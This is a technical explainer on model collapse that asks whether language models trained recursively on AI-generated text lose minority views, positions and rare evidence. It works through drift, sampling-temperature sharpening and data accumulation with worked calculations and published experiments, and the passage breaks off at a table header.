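# Loss of minority views when language models are trained on AI-generated text

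## What it means for a minority view to be lost

Developers train large language models on human text. People then publish what the models write, and some of it ends up in the training data for later models. This can degrade the later models, a problem called model collapse, and in its early form they lose rare content first. Researchers have measured this mostly on words, sentences and images. A minority view is a position, argument or piece of evidence that appears in a small share of the texts on its subject, so it is also rare content and might be lost in the same way. Whether it is, and whether anyone could recover it from the remaining text, depends a good deal on what "lost" means.

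### From a corpus to a model and back

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) In their example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". Training determines these probabilities. The model predicts the next word of a text in its corpus, the body of text it trains on, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to make the word that actually follows more likely next time. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue any text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant.

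To generate text, the software picks the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Over many tries, it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Whatever was rare in the corpus therefore has a low probability in the model and rarely appears in its output. The low-probability part of a distribution is called its tail, though there is no agreed cutoff for where it begins.

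Developers often do not sample words in exact proportion to their probabilities. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point to a setting called temperature, which raises the probability of likely words and lowers that of unlikely ones when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities above become roughly 58%, 33%, 7% and 2%, so "that" loses three quarters of its share. Another common setting allows only the few most likely words, and with a limit of two, "that" could never appear. Such a systematic shift towards common content is called sharpening.

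Synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, enters the next model's training data when people post it online and it is collected by the web crawls that supply most training text. Developers also generate it for training because human text is running short. Recursive training means training each generation of models on text that includes the output of earlier generations. Experimenters can do this by replacement, discarding the old text at every generation, or by accumulation, keeping the old text and adding the new. Either method can also include human text newly collected for each generation.

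Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* paper whose experiment made the idea widely known. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with far less variety. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of the term, only one of which is the disappearance of real tail data. Several of the others concern average error on real text, which can hold steady while performance on rare material gets worse. For minority views, the early stage is the one to worry about, and a model in that stage would still write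 good prose.

### A position, an argument, a piece of evidence

In most texts on an invented dispute over street lighting, the author assumes that lamps should burn all night, while a minority hold that villages should switch them off at midnight. One unusual argument for the minority position is that drivers slow down on a dark road, so the lamps improve safety less than they seem to. One piece of evidence for this argument is a tally of road accidents that a parish council made over two winters, one lit and one dark, and printed in its newsletter in 1983. Suppose a corpus holds 100,000 documents about street lighting. In 10,000 of them the author wants the lamps off, 300 contain the argument about drivers, and two report the tally.

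*Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (Chen, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset built on much the same division. It has 907 disputed claims, such as the claim that animals should have lawful rights, with 11,164 short arguments for or against them and 8,092 paragraphs of evidence. The arguments average about 12 tokens and the evidence paragraphs 168. Paid workers wrote about 4,500 of the arguments as paraphrases, and the dataset groups wordings that make the same point about a claim. This grouping is reasonable because an argument that fits into a dozen words can keep its meaning however much it is reworded. Most evidence can't, because it becomes little more than rumour once the rewording drops details such as the year, the figures and the name of the parish.

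This affects how far results about rare words, which most experiments have counted, apply to minority views. Names and figures are rare words, so the loss of rare words is probably a fair proxy for the loss of evidence. But the position consists entirely of common words (villages, lamps, off, midnight), so a model could lose most of its rare vocabulary and still state it.

The opposite failure is also possible, where a position keeps its share of the text but the distinctive case for it gradually disappears. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports an analogous result for generators of clothing pictures retrained on a mixture of real and generated images. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original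 share. Noise added between rounds had pushed pictures of other items over the category's loose boundary and scattered the typical bags. We can't infer from these pictures how opinions will behave, but they show how a count of a category can miss the loss of its most typical examples. A count of documents that favour dark villages would likewise miss the disappearance of the argument about drivers.

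### Rare by share, rare by count

The position on street lamps is rare by share, at 10% of the documents on its subject, but not by count, at 10,000 documents. The parish tally is rare by both measures. In a large corpus, a view with a very small share can still appear in many documents. Jurafsky and Martin report that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. A view that took up 0.1% of that text would fill 15 billion tokens, or about 15 million documents of a thousand tokens each.

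A tenth of the population may write much more or much less than a tenth of the text. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of it. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, add that a community's writing can be in the tail for many reasons besides its quantity. For instance, some languages build long words out of smaller parts and so have unusually many rare word forms.

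A view can be lost by chance, and the risk depends on how many documents contain it. Suppose the next corpus on street lighting consists of 100,000 documents drawn at random from the present one and copied faithfully. A kind of document with share *q* is missing from *n* draws with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, which for small *q* is close to e^(−*qn*), where *qn* is the expected count. The two reports of the parish tally have a 14% chance of both vanishing in the first round. If the process repeats, the chance that they are gone by the tenth round is about 71%. Their average number across runs stays at two, because they tend to multiply in the minority of runs where they survive. This random change is called drift, and it favours no side. If all new text is copied from old text, a kind of document that disappears cannot return, so a share of zero is called an absorbing state. The 300 documents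 with the argument about drivers are very unlikely to disappear within ten rounds, and the 10,000 that take the position are even less likely to.

Sharpening depends on a view's share of the documents rather than their number. Lowering the temperature makes a view that is less likely than its rivals even rarer. A view with 15 million documents is practically safe from drift, but sharpening can still shrink it if a rival view is more common.

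Evidence suggests that how well a model learns rare text depends on both how often the text appears in the training data and what share of the data it makes up. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends causally on how many training documents mention the things in the question and its answer. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted passages, biographies and test questions between zero and 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of repetitions, models trained on the larger corpus memorized the text less well. Models could also forget inserted text that did not appear again later in training.

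In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models on the mixture. Learning dropped abruptly when the biographies' share of the mixture fell below a critical level. Below that level, the models learned almost none of the biographies, and longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity uses it where it most reduces prediction error, and that learning a small part of the corpus reduces error too little to take priority.

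It is uncertain how far these results apply to minority views. A share of 20% is not small, the models were tiny, and the critical share falls as models grow. A model also can't infer an invented birthplace from the rest of the corpus, whereas a position on street lamps is closely related to other opinions about safety, money and the night sky. The results probably apply most to the parish tally and least to the position.

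### Four levels of loss

When someone complains that a view has been lost, any of four things may have happened:

1. The view is gone from the corpus.
2. The model can no longer produce it, whatever the prompt.
3. The model produces it only when asked.
4. The model offers it, but few readers meet it.

A view is most plainly lost when it is missing from the training corpus, as when neither copy of the 1983 newsletter makes it into the next training set. The tally may still survive on paper in the parish archive, but the model isn't trained on it. Recursive training isn't the only possible cause, since a website can close or a filter can discard the page.

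A model can sometimes still produce a view that is missing from its training corpus. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeatedly trained a small pretrained model on its own output, restarting from the original pretrained weights at each generation. After ten generations, the corpus retained 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% predicted from drift alone. Something outside the corpus was restoring rare words, most likely the pretrained weights. Conversely, in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the models could not recite the biographies even though these were in the corpus all along. Retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers, can make up for such a gap if the document survives somewhere.

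If a model gives a view only when asked for it, the view is easy to mistake for lost. Asked whether villages should light their streets all night, a model might discuss only safety and crime. Asked for the best case for switching the lamps off, it might give the argument about drivers at once, because a prompt changes the probability of every word that follows. But somebody who has never heard of the argument will not know to ask for it. What people ask for also determines what models write, and so what the next corpus contains. Jarvis and colleagues similarly argue that a multilingual model's output is unlikely to collapse in the way it would if the model wrote unprompted, because users tell it which language to write in. They add that such steering can introduce its own biases.

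A view can also be lost even if the model offers it, when it appears late in a long answer or on a page that few people open. Ranking, layout and readers' habits cause this kind of loss. Chen and colleagues observed in 2019 that search engines optimise for the query and for the popularity of documents, without regard to the diversity of perspectives in them.

Recursive training can remove a view from the corpus and, as a result, from the next model. It can also lower the view's share of the corpus without removing it, which makes the model more likely to offer the view only on request. This can happen even when developers keep all the old data and add to it. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 documents on street lighting support switching the lamps off, and developers add 900,000 synthetic documents that never mention the idea. The 10,000 documents remain, but their share falls from 10% to 1%. Recursive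 training does not directly affect whether readers encounter a view that the model does offer. However, what readers encounter can indirectly affect later training, because people seldom write about views they have never met, and their writing is the fresh human text used in the next round.

### Where researchers disagree

There are three positions in this debate. Jarvis and colleagues hold that recursive training erases rare views, with each generation of models favouring dominant viewpoints more than the last. A second position is that developers prevent this in practice by keeping old text and adding to it. Schaeffer and colleagues come close to this position, although they expect some tail data to be lost and call the amount and speed unclear. A third is that views are narrowing mainly for other reasons, such as post-training, which would apply even if no model were trained on another's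 output. The three positions disagree on four questions: whether opinions disappear the way rare words do, whether successive models and the people who use them are becoming less diverse, how much of the training text is machine-written and what filters remove, and whether anyone could recover a lost view from the remaining text alone.

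## The case that recursion erases rare views

Shumailov and colleagues show that if each model trains only on text from the model before it, variety eventually runs out, even when every model learns its corpus perfectly. Jarvis and colleagues extend the argument from rare words to the views of marginalised communities. They argue that these views are already rare, so recursion will remove them first, long before the text stops making sense.

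Shumailov and colleagues attribute the loss to three kinds of error that compound from one generation to the next. The main one arises because a corpus is a finite sample, which can miss rare content by chance. The second occurs when the model is too simple for the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters of points can peak in the empty space between them. Similarly, a language model might blend the opinions of two camps into a compromise that neither wrote. The third occurs when the training procedure settles on a poor fit even though a better one exists.

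*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds a cause that developers control, the settings they use when sampling text. Most of the case that minority views will be lost rests on drift from finite samples and sharpening from these settings.

### Drift

When *n* documents are copied at random, a view with share *p* is missing from the copies with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Its share among the copies has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the next generation starts from that new share. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, identifies this as the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use to describe a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carrier.

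To get the chance of loss over several generations, it helps to follow a single document. When *n* is large, the number of copies the document leaves in the next corpus is close to a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. It leaves no copy with probability 37%, one copy with probability 37%, and two or more with probability 26%. Let *x*_*k* be the probability that no descendants remain after *k* generations. The line is extinct by then if the line of every first-generation copy dies out within the remaining *k* − 1 generations. For Poisson numbers of copies this works out to

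*x*_*k* = e^(*x*_(*k*−1) − 1), starting from *x*_0 = 0.

The probability that a single document's line has died out is 0.37 after one generation, then 0.53, 0.63 and 0.69, and it reaches 0.84 by the tenth. If *m* documents contain the view and make up a small part of the corpus, their lines are nearly independent, so the probability that the view is gone within ten generations is about 0.84^*m*. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for this branching approximation and proves that the true probability of loss is never higher.

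For a view with a share of 0.1%, the results are:

| Documents in the corpus | Documents with the view | Gone after one generation | Gone within ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically never | about 3 in 100 million |

In the corpus of 10,000, the view almost never disappears in a single round, but it disappears within ten rounds in nearly one run out of five. This compounding is why people worry about recursion. The corpus of 100,000 weakens the case, because the view has the same share there and is practically safe. A view with 100 documents has an even chance of lasting about 290 generations, or 24 years at one generation a month.

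Suresh and colleagues similarly find that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. They checked this on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using simple models that predict each word from the few before it and generating a million tokens per generation. Their bounds, derived for single words, also held for longer word sequences. They conclude that this loss is slow, at least in models this simple.

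In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that training on purely synthetic data always ends in total collapse, where the model, given some context, puts all its probability on one next token. They also prove that each token's chance of being the one left equals its original share. Applied to views, this means that a view with a 0.1% share has a 99.9% chance of eventually being lost, whatever the size of the corpus, and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only view left. But total collapse can take a very long time. The expected number of generations grows at least in proportion to the sample size *n* and at most with its square, and in simulations it stayed close to proportional. In their model, the chance that two random draws differ shrinks by a fraction of only 1/*n* per generation. Seddik and colleagues call the purely synthetic setting a worst case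 that is unlikely in practice.

The best reply for this position is that the relevant *n* may be far smaller than the corpus. Seddik and colleagues' result applies to one context at a time, and they note that a corpus contains so many different contexts that each has few samples. What a model writes about street lamps in villages depends mostly on the documents about that subject. If three of 300 such documents contain an unusual argument, the argument has a 60% chance of vanishing within ten generations, even if the whole corpus contains billions of documents. It is unclear how much weight this reply deserves, because the mathematical model treats every context separately, whereas a neural network shares what it learns between similar contexts. Text about motorway lighting or other village disputes could therefore help preserve the argument.

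Riis gives another reason to doubt that a view is safe just because its words are common. He studied models that predict each word from the previous few and fall back on a shorter stretch of text when they have not seen the longer one. Such a model often loses the longer context it needs to reproduce a phrase before it loses the words themselves, so its output remains fluent but becomes more generic. "Drivers slow down on a dark road" could disappear in this way even if the vocabulary lost no words. Riis illustrates the effect with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that looks back two words and generates 120,000 tokens in each of ten generations. He does not claim that modern language models, which can connect words much further apart, literally behave like this.

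### Sharpening

A large corpus offers little protection against sharpening. Suppose that sampling acted on whole views, so that software picked a position at random and then wrote a document defending it. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With two rival views, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) therefore become

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/τ).

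If the next model learns these odds exactly, sampling from it at the same temperature raises them to the power 1/τ again. After *k* generations, the exponent is (1/τ)^*k*.

At a temperature of 0.9, a view with a 10% share, or odds of 1 to 9, would fall to 8.0% after one generation, about 2.4% after five, and about 0.2% after ten. These percentages don't depend on the size of the corpus. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, the view would go from 10,000 documents to about 180 in ten generations and about two in fifteen, when drift could easily eliminate it.

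A cutoff can remove minority views even faster. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the likeliest options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. If it acted on whole views with a total of 0.9, the majority view would reach that total alone, and the minority view would be gone in one generation. Dohmatob and colleagues distinguish this tail cutting from the tail narrowing that a lower temperature causes. Xie and Hu stress that either way the pruned text becomes the next training set, so nothing in the next model's training data shows that anything is missing.

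Language models, however, sample one token at a time rather than whole views, and a view's share of the output is the total probability of all the texts that express it. The effect of temperature therefore depends on how writers word each view as well as on how many hold it. Suppose the first word of a text settles its position. If supporters of all-night lighting use nine different first words, each in 10% of texts, and opponents use a single one in the remaining 10%, all ten words are equally likely, so temperature changes nothing and the minority keeps its 10%. If instead the supporters all begin with the same word and the opponents are split evenly among ten others, one generation at temperature 0.9 reduces the minority's share to 6.3%, compared with 8.0% in the whole-view calculation.

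A minority view with a slogan may therefore be fairly safe, or at least safer than an argument that every author words differently. Many tokens have no bearing on the position, and sharpening their probabilities makes the prose blander without changing what it argues. The fall from 10% to 0.2% shows how strongly a small preference can compound, but it isn't a prediction of what would happen to a real view at a temperature of 0.9. Measuring that would require classifying the positions in the generated texts.

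### What a cut tail does to the next model

In language, a few items are very common and many are rare. Dohmatob and colleagues represent this with a power law, in which the item at rank *i* has probability proportional to *i*^(−β), with β greater than 1. A training set of *T*_0 examples then contains items only down to a rank of about *T*_0^(1/β). With β = 1.5 and a million examples, that is around rank 10,000. A model trained on these examples cannot produce the rarer items, so the next model's training data lacks them even with plain sampling.

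Suppose an idealised learner gets an item right only if it has seen the item in training. Its error keeps falling as it trains on more human data, at a predictable rate known as a scaling law. If it trains on synthetic data instead, its error levels off once the amount of that data passes the amount that the model generating it learned from. More synthetic text then doesn't help, because it repeats items the learner has already seen. When each model in a chain trains on the previous model's output, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

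At the plateau, all the learner's remaining errors come from the missing tail. This learner is a crude approximation of a language model. Like the experiments with invented biographies, it applies better to the parish tally than to positions.

Dohmatob and colleagues also observed the loss of rare abilities in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Large divisors are rare among random pairs, and the model learned divisors in bursts, roughly one group at a time. A new model trained on the first one's answers failed to learn some of the divisors that a model trained on correct answers had mastered.

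### The experiments on language models

In their *Nature* experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a now dated model that Meta released in 2022 and that is more than 3,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikitext-2, split the text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next generation on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They continued to generation 9 and ran the procedure five times.

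They generated the text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and returns the best one at the end. This is an extreme form of sharpening, because it searches for the most probable text instead of drawing at random in proportion to probability.

The model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. When later generations saw no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the deterioration was minor, with plotted averages between about 32 and 42. That comparison isn't quite clean, because the models given original data also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

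Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, which fits the loss of tails. They also began to produce text that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a passage about the builders of English church towers, generation 0 continued with confused but recognisable remarks on architecture, while generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A collapsing model can therefore produce its own long tail of errors, and a test that only counted unusual text would score it as diverse.

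Shumailov and colleagues measured average perplexity over all the tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles. That average can't show which content suffered most, and they did not count positions, arguments or pieces of evidence. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), which makes a parallel argument about linguistic diversity, suggests that collapse in language is likely to be subtle and hard to detect, in which case average perplexity is a poor way to find it.

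The result depends heavily on the use of beam search. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeated the procedure with six ways of generating text and two small models, GPT-2 from 2019 and the newer SmolLM2. With beam search, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13 to 89 over nine generations. With plain sampling, it rose only from 13.4 to 14.8, and the diversity of the text hardly changed. Drayson and colleagues call the collapse under beam search unrealistic because developers rarely use beam search for open-ended writing, and they left it out of their later experiments.

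More ordinary sharpening did have strong effects. At a temperature of 0.9, the setting in the calculation above, diversity fell by about 70% in both models over nine generations. SmolLM2's score fell from 83 to 24, compared with 89 for human text. Nucleus sampling with a total probability of 0.95 lowered SmolLM2's score from 87 to 47. This is probably the best evidence that a mild preference for likely tokens compounds in a real language model. However, the score is based on repeated word sequences within a document, so it doesn't measure whether the texts defend unusual positions or all defend the same one.

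With plain sampling, GPT-2's diversity score rose from 95 to almost 100, but its text ended up little like human writing and its perplexity doubled. A weak model can therefore fail to preserve what people wrote even without sharpening.

Dohmatob and colleagues tried a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens, gave the model the first 96 tokens of each, and trained its successor on the 32 tokens it wrote in response. They sampled at a temperature of 0.9 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The first generation of synthetic data was still useful for training, but the second was much less so. Mixing in 2% of original text repaired much of the damage. Seddik and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a small model that learned to write Shakespeare letter by letter. It moved steadily away from the first generation when trained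 only on synthetic text, but stayed close to it when they added real text. Both results suggest that developers could defend against this damage by keeping old text or collecting fresh human text.

A newer finding casts doubt on the speed of collapse in some experiments. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined models of 1 to 4 billion parameters trained repeatedly on their own continuations. Generation software often takes a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. If a whole batch shares one seed, every text gets the same draws at each step, so the same words tend to appear in the same places in unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes those words more probable, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the same draws tend to produce them again, more often.

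When one seed was shared and reused in this way, seven models went from almost no repetition to having only 4.5% to 38% of four-word sequences unique within three generations. With a separate seed for each text, at least 98% stayed unique. Liu and Han also found duplicates in the released data of a peer-reviewed study on model collapse, in about the numbers that a shared seed would produce. In terms of drift, a shared seed makes the effective *n* tiny because thousands of draws behave like very few.

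The error cannot explain the *Nature* result, because beam search makes no random draws. Even after correcting the error with independent seeds, Liu and Han found that five of the eight models they tested drifted slowly and the other three became incoherent within three generations. Still, the error suggests that estimates of how fast rare content disappears should rely less on the most dramatic curves and more on slow drift and the effects of ordinary sampling settings.

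### From rare words to marginalised viewpoints

Shumailov and colleagues connect their result to people only once, remarking that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups. Jarvis and colleagues develop this into a full argument in a position paper, but the evidence weakens as the argument proceeds.

People who argue that recursion erases rare views start from the claim that it removes low-probability content first. Mathematical results and experiments on words support this claim, at least for models that train on little besides synthetic text.

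They then claim that the text of marginalised communities lies in the tail. For languages, they measured this by computing the perplexity that GPT-2 assigns to sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. English and French had low perplexity, while Indonesian and Albanian had higher perplexity and so lay nearer the tail. When they added generated sentences to the data, all the languages shifted towards lower perplexity and began to overlap.

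Jarvis and colleagues rightly call this test preliminary. GPT-2 learned mostly from English, so the perplexities partly reflect how unfamiliar each language is to that model. The caption and the main text give different numbers of sentences (15,000 or 16,000) and of generated samples (5,000 per language or 2,000 in all). The caption also lists Swedish and Polish as the worst affected, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that languages with the fewest resources suffer most. The test measured how predictable sentences were in different languages, not what they said.

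Jarvis and colleagues have no comparable measurement for viewpoints. They rely on the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender and colleagues, which argued that language models favour the dominant viewpoints of the websites they learn from. Jarvis and colleagues infer that each generation will over-represent those viewpoints more than the last. One of their examples is a word that a marginalised group has reclaimed from its use as an insult. Most older text uses the word in the old sense, so the new sense is rare in the training data at first, and models trained on one another's output may keep restoring the old sense. Bender and colleagues call this value-lock.

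The inference is reasonable, particularly where sharpening occurs, but communities and viewpoints are less alike than it implies. Members of a marginalised group may agree with the majority on most subjects, and people who are not marginalised may hold unpopular views, for example about street lamps. A model could stop writing in a community's dialect and still report the community's political demands, or the reverse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites Jarvis and colleagues for the claim that the erosion of tails can have uneven social and linguistic consequences, but the citation is not further evidence for it.

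Two of the experiments that Jarvis and colleagues cite are closer to the question. Wyllie and colleagues (2024) studied how the representation of groups changes when models learn from earlier models' output. Jarvis and colleagues take from this work the idea that model collapse erases under-represented communities, but they also acknowledge that the datasets were highly controlled. The results therefore concern social groups under laboratory conditions, and extending them to arguments on the open web is again an inference.

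Wang and colleagues (2025) studied political content by repeatedly fine-tuning GPT-2 on its own output, starting from a balanced set of American media articles. The model came to favour right-leaning material. This is a measured change in something like opinion, though in a model from 2019. The experiment supports the claim that recursion can shift a model's politics, but it does not show that the rarest positions disappear first, because the side that declined was not a minority view in the starting set. If a view can decline from an equal start, its share of the corpus is not the only thing that affects whether it persists.

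Finally, Jarvis and colleagues argue that small communities will reach collapse sooner than large ones. They reason that synthetic text is cheap everywhere, while producing human text depends on money and internet access. Poorer communities may therefore end up with less text overall and a larger proportion of it synthetic. They also foresee a race in which communities have to flood the web with synthetic text in their own languages to keep their share of future training data, degrading the data they are trying to protect. They present this as plausible, without measurements. In the best case they consider, every community has the same proportion of synthetic text and faces similar degradation.

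They also discuss whether losing rare content might be good. In experiments on iterated learning, where each person learns an artificial language from the previous learner's attempts, the language becomes more regular and easier to learn. Recursion might likewise remove errors, since there are many ways to be wrong and each particular mistake should be rare. Jarvis and colleagues reply that the language in such experiments can also become less expressive, unless something reintroduces what the learners forgot. Another problem is that neither drift nor sharpening depends on whether a document is true. A mistake repeated on thousands of websites is safe from drift and may become more common through sharpening, while the parish council's tally can vanish by chance even if it is accurate.

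## The case that real training avoids the loss

In the experiments with the worst results, each model trained only on text from the model before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this design caused the damage and is unrealistic. In practice, old text stays online as synthetic text is added, and developers train on both. Documents that oppose lighting villages all night, for example, would then still be in the corpus when the tenth model trains.

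Developers' published accounts of their training data mostly support this picture. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) compares the published sources of three model families and finds that developers reused old datasets and added to them. For example, Microsoft trained Phi-2 on the code and synthetic textbooks it had used for Phi-1.5, plus filtered web pages. There is less evidence for recent models because most developers stopped listing their sources after 2023.

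### What changes when the old text stays

If the original 100,000 documents on street lighting are kept, and each generation adds 100,000 more copied at random from everything in the pool so far, the pool holds 1.1 million documents after ten rounds. These always include the two original reports of the parish tally. Under replacement, reports of the tally had a 71% chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

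The originals' share can still shrink if no model ever copies them, but that is unlikely. The first batch contains no copy of the tally with probability e^(−2). If that happens, the pool has doubled and the originals' share of it has halved, so the probability that the second batch also contains no copy is e^(−1). For the third batch it is e^(−2/3), and so on. The chance that no model reproduces the tally in ten rounds is the product of these probabilities, about 0.3%.

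Accumulation also slows drift for views that are not about to vanish. If the original corpus counts as batch 1, batch *k* makes up 1/*k* of the pool when it arrives. A chance excess or shortage of a view in that batch therefore shifts the view's share of the pool by only 1/*k* as much as it would if the batch replaced the pool, and adds 1/*k*² as much variance. From *k* = 2 onwards, these variance fractions sum to about 0.64, so all future generations together add less variance to a view's share than a single round of replacement would.

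### The evidence from regression and language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a result of the same form for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model fits its weights to *T* real examples. It then produces *T* new examples by applying those weights to the same inputs and adding random noise with variance σ². The test error is the average squared error on real data, not counting the noise that no model could predict. After *n* generations it is

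replacement: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

accumulation: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so under accumulation the error is never more than 65% higher than that of the first model. Under replacement, the error after 100 generations is 100 times that of the first model.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the difference by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a scheme in which the *n*th model trains on *nT* examples, all generated by the model before it. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The extra data slows the growth, so the error is only about 5.2 times the first model's after 100 generations, but it has no upper limit unless the old data is kept.

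They found the same contrast in small language models, which they trained from scratch at every generation. The original corpus was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. The table gives each model's loss (the natural logarithm of its perplexity) on held-out stories.

| Model | Sampling temperature | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
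|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

When data accumulated, the GPT-2 models got slightly better, probably because the fourth trained on four times as much text. A fourth model trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic corpus had a loss of 2.18.

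The temperature 0.3 row is the most striking because sampling at that temperature is severe sharpening. Under replacement, it ruined the model, raising the loss to 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000. Under accumulation, it made almost no difference to the average loss. But TinyStories is a poor test for minority views because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it for kindergarten-age readers, so it contained few unusual human arguments to lose.

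*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to the settings in which Shumailov and colleagues had demonstrated collapse. In one of these, a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. Replacement eventually shrinks the curve's variance to zero. With accumulation, the curve keeps 84% of its variance on average, however many generations follow, even if each generation draws only ten samples. Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples of instructions and responses. Loss on real examples rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation.

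An image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues bears more directly on rare content. They trained a generator on photographs of faces and accumulated its output in the training data. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but they no longer included glasses or accessories. The model could still accurately reconstruct a real photograph of someone wearing glasses, so it could represent features that it no longer produced unprompted. If language models behave similarly, a model could retain a minority view but offer it only on request.

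### When the training budget is fixed

Training on a pool of data that grows with every generation would take ever more computing power. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which everything stays in the pool, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Vu and colleagues consider this the closest match to how developers work.

In five settings, including language models trained on TinyStories, the error was lower than under replacement but higher than under full accumulation. It usually levelled off, though Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody had yet proved that it must.

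Sampling brings back part of the risk for very rare evidence. Suppose the pool has grown to a million documents and only the two original newsletters contain the parish tally. A random training set of 100,000 documents has a 90% chance of missing each newsletter and an 81% chance of missing both, so most models would be trained without the tally. But the next developer draws again from the same pool, so a tally missing from one training set can still appear in the next. Each training set would almost certainly include the argument about drivers, since it would contain about 30 of the 300 documents that make it.

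### Sharpening and fresh human text

Keeping old text works well against drift because random errors in different batches partly cancel. It works less well against sharpening, whose effects add up because it pushes in the same direction every time. In the earlier calculation, where a temperature of 0.9 acts on whole views, replacement cut a view's share from 10% to 0.2% in ten generations. If developers instead keep all old text and add an equally large synthetic batch each generation, the share is still 6.3% after ten generations and about 3.5% after a hundred. It keeps falling, but more and more slowly, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

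Fresh human text can stop the fall. Suppose each corpus consists of 10% new human writing and 90% text from the latest model, and that 10% of what people write always supports the view. The first model's output contains the view at 8.0%, so its share of the next corpus is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 8.0% = 8.2%.

Repeating the step lowers the share to 6.8%, then 5.6%, and to 2.8% after ten generations. It settles near 2.5%. At that level, the view makes up 1.7% of the model's output, which contributes 1.5 percentage points to the next corpus, and human writing contributes the other 1. The view survives, but at a quarter of its share among human writers, and readers of the model's output see it even less often.

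| How developers build each corpus | After 10 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
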